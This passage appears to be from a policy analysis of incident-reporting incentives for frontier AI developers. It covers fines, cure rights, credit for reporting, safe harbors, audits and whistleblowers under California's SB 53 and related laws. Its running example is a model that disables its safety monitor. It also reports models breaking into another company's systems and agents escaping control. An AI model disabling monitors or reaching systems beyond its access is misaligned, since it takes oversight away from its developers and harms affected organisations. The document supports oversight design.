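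The developer chooses the cheaper course, so it expects to pay the lower of the two costs if the fault occurs. It would spend at most that amount beforehand to prevent the fault.

Giving every developer a right to cure weakens deterrence without bringing early reports. The developer expects to lose only $2 million, so it has little reason to pay for a better monitor. It may be more willing to read its logs, but it doesn't tell the authority what it finds.

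Immediate enforcement without credit for reporting encourages the most care, since the developer would spend up to $12 million on prevention. But the developer would not report the incident, because a report would prove the $20 million violation. The penalty for hiding the incident would have to rise from $30 million to $120 million before reporting became cheaper. With full credit for reporting, a $20 million penalty for hiding it would be enough. At today's maximum fines, credit would save a reporting developer only about $1 million, so it matters little. It would matter much more if legislatures raised the fines for the violations that a report would reveal.

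Credit brings the report within days, but it slightly weakens the developer's incentive to take care. The most the developer would spend on prevention falls from $12 million to $10 million. The authority can restore most of that by charging reporters a modest fine. With a $1.5 million fine, reporting would cost $11.5 million, still less than staying silent. The margin is thin, though. If the true chance of detection is below about 17%, silence is cheaper even with a full waiver, and the developer won't report.

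A confidential no-fault channel would draw reports from a different kind of developer, one that was going to repair the model anyway. This developer pays the $6 million whether or not it reports. Reporting in confidence adds only the cost of writing the report, while silence carries a 20% chance of $4 million in bad publicity, or $800,000 on average. The developer therefore has a reason to report even without a fine, but one that wants to leave the fault unrepaired does not. If this channel replaced penalties altogether, a reluctant developer's spending on prevention would fall to $2 million, as under a universal cure right.

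The tiered rule treats the disabled monitor the same way immediate enforcement does, because that fault is clearly not minor. The rule saves time on minor faults such as wrong file formats and outdated addresses, though developers may become slightly more careless about them. It needs to be combined with credit for reporting to bring in reports of anything serious.

### Making silence riskier

Raising the probability of detection reduces the penalty needed to encourage reporting. At a detection probability of 20%, the penalty for silence must reach $40 million before the developer will report the $10 million fault. At 50%, a silent developer is as likely to be caught as to escape detection, so a $10 million penalty is enough. New York's original maximum of $10 million for a first violation would have been just enough, but only if the detection probability were at least 50% and developers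 that reported received a full waiver.

Audits and employees could together raise the probability that far. If an auditor had a 20% chance of finding the event and employees had a 22% chance of reporting it, and these chances were independent of each other and of the original 20%, the total would be about 50%. Under a $1 million cap, this would raise the cost of the largest fault worth reporting from $250,000 to $1 million, but the worst faults would still not be worth reporting.

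California has not built much of this yet. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement therefore depends on media reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions.

Employees also take a considerable risk by reporting. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California's penalty for violating whistleblower protections is only $10,000 per violation. In the example with a $40 million penalty for silence, each percentage point of detection probability costs a silent developer $500,000 on average. A $10,000 fine would hardly deter a company willing to conceal a fault from intimidating the person most likely to reveal it. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that legislators consider protecting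 people who report dangerous conduct that breaks a company's policy but no law, and possibly protecting contractors as well. Contractors ran several of the tests that went wrong in 2026, so their staff may see what a developer's own employees do not.

*Frontier AI Auditing* mentions bounties for people who know that a company has withheld something important from its auditors. A bounty could tempt an employee to bypass the company's own safety team and report directly to the authority. The law could reduce that danger by offering the same bounty to an employee who reports internally first, if the company then fails to act.

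In November 2026, California state officials recommended broader incident reporting and independent testing at every stage of a model's development, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The governor had recently signed two laws that would help supply auditors for this testing. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

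Audits can backfire if a developer responds by keeping fewer records. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organization GovAI, therefore recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve. Without such a rule, a developer could keep the probability at 20% by deleting its logs every week.

Auditors who depend on a few clients may also be captured by them and learn to overlook faults. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a body to oversee the auditors, modeled on the one that oversees the accountants of American public companies. The body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and withdraw the accreditation of a firm that had missed obvious faults. Its board would include many people from outside the AI and auditing industries. Repeating even one audit in ten would give auditors a reason to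 be thorough, since they couldn't know which audits would be repeated.

### Who wants a right to cure?

Anthropic has come closest to asking for notice-and-cure in a frontier law. Its 2025 transparency proposal would have let attorneys general seek civil penalties for material violations only after companies had 30 days to cure them, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* gives part of the reasoning, which is that making it illegal for a lab to lie about complying with its framework would focus enforcement on purposeful misconduct.

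That is a sensible aim for honest mistakes in published documents. It would not help with the disabled monitor, even though the period is half as long as in Texas. A shorter cure period reduces the public's wait after a notice, but it gives the developer no new reason to come forward on day 0, because the period starts only when the authority already knows about the problem.

By June 2026 Anthropic was also asking for much tougher sanctions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, it proposed that governments be able to block models with a significant risk of catastrophic harm, and that civil penalties depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. A legislature could combine the two proposals by allowing a cure for a first honest lapse and penalizing deliberate or repeated ones heavily. It would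 still have to reward developers that report a lapse before anyone else notices it.

Trade associations have mostly objected to the duties themselves. In May 2025 the Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and other groups wrote to New York's legislative leaders about the RAISE bill. Their primary concern was that it regulated developers before deployment, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025). A cure period would not have resolved that objection, because it softens the penalty for breaking a rule but leaves the rule in place.

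Attorneys general have more direct experience of cure periods, though from privacy law. California's attorney general opposed the cure right in the state's privacy act because companies could break the law until someone noticed. Attorneys general have an interest in opposing cure rights, which take away cases they could win. But the same argument also underlies the first row of the table, and it is stronger for an event that nobody outside the company can see.

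Safety organizations tend to favor leniency for companies that come forward, which differs from a right to cure. GovAI's brief recommends a trial of safe harbors for candid, early reports, along with independent investigations of serious incidents.

### Safe harbors for developers and for auditors

Several AI proposals include a "safe harbor", but they protect different people. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes credit for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations, but the safe harbor it formally recommends is for auditors and independent researchers, who have far less money than the companies they examine. An auditor that fears a lawsuit over a critical report, for example because the developer's share price fell, may decline to examine the riskiest models. Researchers also risk losing their accounts, because the tests they need to run often violate developers' terms of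 service.

The protection would therefore cover both lawsuits and account suspensions. It would apply only to people who tested in good faith under published rules, responsibly disclosed what they found and did not misuse sensitive information. In a dispute, they would have to show afterwards that they had met these conditions. A developer could offer much of this protection by contract without waiting for a statute.

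A safe harbor of this kind makes it riskier to stay silent but doesn't change the developer's own penalties, so it doesn't reduce the developer's reason to be careful. The paper is much more cautious about shielding developers, and warns that a broad liability shield in exchange for shallow audits would give companies "something for nothing".

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes shielding developers from liability that arises from taking part in its reporting system, on the model of environmental and financial regulation. Companies may otherwise fear that a report will expose them to liability, and a duty to disclose test results may even discourage them from testing rigorously. The paper pairs this shield with legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Both are necessary. Without the sanctions, a reluctant developer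 could stay silent at no extra risk.

Kolt and colleagues also suggest ways to encourage reporting without lowering any fine. Only developers that contributed information would receive warnings from the others. The government would know who sent each report, but rival companies would see it without the name. Under a voluntary scheme, developers could pay a deposit on joining and get it back in installments as long as they took part in good faith. Losing a $40 million deposit for staying silent would cost a developer as much as a $40 million fine, even in a state that caps fines at $1 million. But developers would have to agree to the deposit, and those with the most to hide might refuse.

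The 2025 California report, by Bommasani and colleagues, discusses safe harbors for developers more briefly, treating underreporting as one of the main problems for any incident system and suggesting that safe harbors or other incentives may help. Its more detailed safe harbor proposal, like the one in *Frontier AI Auditing*, is for researchers. A legislator who cites either document in support of immunity for developers overstates what it recommends.

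*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's 2026 report on implementing SB 53, offers a reason to value reports above fines. Regulating AI too early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave the public exposed. The report presents SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma because the law produces evidence for later policy. It recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents and build up independent assessment. If evidence is the purpose, it is worth waiving a $1 million fine to get an account of a failure that no official would otherwise have seen. But the state can rely on that account only if someone can check it, so this argument supports combining credit for reporting with verification.

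### Should near misses be mandatory?

The developers and GovAI disagree most sharply about events that hurt nobody. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, wants companies to share most near misses voluntarily. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that broad mandatory triggers would bury important reports among unimportant ones. It adds that companies share less when they fear a penalty, a lawsuit or the loss of a competitive advantage. The Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and the Forum reports that this has led to concrete safety improvements.

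GovAI wants the law to require reports of near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. The events of 2026 support its position. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) points out that after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. The voluntary agreement was more than a year old by then. Members may have told one another about some of these incidents in confidence, but the authorities and the public learned of them only later.

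The table suggests why a voluntary channel is not enough. Such a channel appeals to developers that intend to repair the fault, but a public authority most needs to hear about those that do not. But a duty to report every odd result would be hard to obey, especially for laboratories whose test environments leak. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms and revising it as reports come in.

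A workable compromise would require developers to report a few kinds of near miss, such as a model that disables a monitor outside a test designed to provoke this, or one that reaches another organization's systems. Developers could report everything else confidentially to a body with no power to punish, as pilots do with NASA. A developer might report a serious violation confidentially and then claim protection, so the statute should provide that a confidential report never satisfies the mandatory duty.

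California has already taken a small step in this direction. Its act, as published on CounselStack, encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the frontier threshold, but it doesn't require or reward those reports.

Some incidents have no developer who could report them. According to Matias and Zhang, University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The company that released such a model may never see the logs. For those cases an authority needs reports from users, victims and security researchers, which giving credit to developers cannot replace.

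### The terms of the credit

A credit with loose terms would have the same effect as a cure right. The credit's deadline should start when any employee has facts that reasonably suggest a reportable event, so that lawyers can't delay it by debating. The Frontier Model Forum objects that short deadlines produce unreliable reports when they are set as if the company had already found the cause. A two-stage report would meet this objection. The engineer's developer would have 72 hours to report that a model disabled a monitor, which version of the model did it, and whether customers use that version. It could send an analysis of the cause a month later.

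A company that misses the 72-hour deadline should still have a reason to report, so the credit should shrink over time instead of vanishing. With the fines in the table, a late reporter could pay at most $2 million before staying silent became cheaper. A penalty that grows each day would allow a larger charge for late reporting.

The report should also contain all the facts the developer has, including any other violation connected with the event. Credit would cover only the violations that the report describes clearly enough for an official to investigate. A note that "some monitoring anomalies occurred in March" would earn no credit. This addresses the worry that developers would flood the authority with trivial reports to gain immunity. A developer that reported a minor fault to distract from a serious one would still owe the full penalty for the serious one.

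The number of reports should be manageable too. If ten developers each filed one every day, the authority would receive 3,650 a year, less than a tenth of the yearly average for NASA's aviation reporting system. Reviewing them could still be expensive, since AI incidents may take longer to understand than a pilot's account of a missed turn. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory cyber-incident reports will cost the US government billions of dollars over ten years. An AI authority would deal with far fewer companies, but it would need staff who can read a model's logs.

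The developer should then correct the failure by restoring a working monitor at once, agreeing on a schedule for the deeper repair, and letting an outsider confirm that it did the work. GovAI similarly recommends that developers make plans to fix failures and that someone follow up. The authority would waive the penalty provisionally and could reinstate it if the developer missed the schedule. It shouldn't require proof that the model will never repeat the behavior, because no test can prove this for a rare fault, and developers would not trust a waiver with an impossible condition.

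### Lawsuits and other states

A waiver under SB 53 does little to protect a developer if the attorney general can use the report to sue under other laws, such as the unfair-competition and nuisance laws in California's suit against OpenAI. The statute should also stop the state from using a credited report as evidence for penalties under those laws, at least for the conduct the report disclosed. The state should still be able to use evidence from other sources and ask a court to stop a continuing danger. The statute should not protect false public assurances, because a developer that told customers its monitors always worked has wronged them even if it later told the state the truth.

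Private suits are harder, because the victims haven't agreed to anything. If the prospect of lawsuits added $5 million to the cost of reporting, the penalty for silence would have to rise from $40 million to $60 million. A legislature could avoid this by barring the suits, but victims would then lose compensation and developers would have less reason to prevent harm. A better rule would keep the report itself out of private cases and let victims prove the same facts by other means. The conflict between encouraging reports and compensating victims should also be less common than it first appears, because a near miss has no victims and serious harm would not qualify for credit anyway. The difficult cases are in between, such as a break-in that leaves another company with a week of repairs.

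Fines in other states can also undo the bargain. Suppose California waives its fine for breaking the framework, but New York and Illinois each charge $1 million for the same lapse. Reporting then costs $12 million, and the total penalty for silence has to rise from $40 million to $50 million. That increase is tolerable at present. If each of those states charged $20 million, the penalty for silence would have to reach $240 million, and California's waiver would be nearly worthless.

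Congress could settle this with a single federal rule, but passing one would be politically difficult. An earlier draft by the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Representative Chip Roy, a Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The state attorneys general could act sooner by agreeing to honor one another's credit when a developer sends all of them the same report. Fifteen attorneys general wrote a joint letter to OpenAI within two weeks of its admission, so an agreement among three seems possible.

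### Exclusions and the price of silence

A developer that deleted logs, misled an auditor or threatened an employee should get no credit for a later report, because it has concealed the fault. Nor should a developer get credit for reporting a fault that has already injured people, because such injuries will usually come to light anyway. This second exclusion should cover only harm that has happened. If it also covered serious danger, as the EPA's policy does, developers would have the least reason to report the faults that regulators most want to know about.

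An exclusion for repeated violations could also discourage reporting. Under a strict rule, a developer that had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, as California alleges of OpenAI, might earn credit for the first report and owe the full penalty for each of the others, so it would report once and then stop. A better rule would deny credit only when a fault recurs because the developer didn't make the correction it promised. The developer would then still have a reason to report a second, different failure.

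This design works only if the penalty for silence is large enough. A percentage of revenue, as Anthropic proposes and the EU already uses, suits companies of very different sizes. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, 3% is $15 million, which is enough for the $10 million fault if the detection probability is 50%, but not if it is 20%. At 20%, the penalty would have to be at least $40 million, and only a developer with more than about $1.3 billion in revenue would face that much. A legislature unwilling to go beyond 3% therefore also needs audits and protected employees.

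The authority also has to give the credit on fixed terms. Developers can then count on it on day 0, and officials who work with the same few companies every month have less room to become too generous. The authority could publish annual figures on how many credits it granted, how many it refused and on what grounds, without naming the companies.

With so few developers, such figures would not show whether the credit works. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists January 1, 2027, as the due date for the state's first annual report on critical safety incidents, but that report will cover only incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed. Auditors could instead read a random tenth of a developer's test logs and count the reportable events. If they found 20, of which the developer had reported 12, they could estimate that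 it was reporting about 60%. Sampling would also make unreported events more likely to be detected, because each would have about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in the sample.
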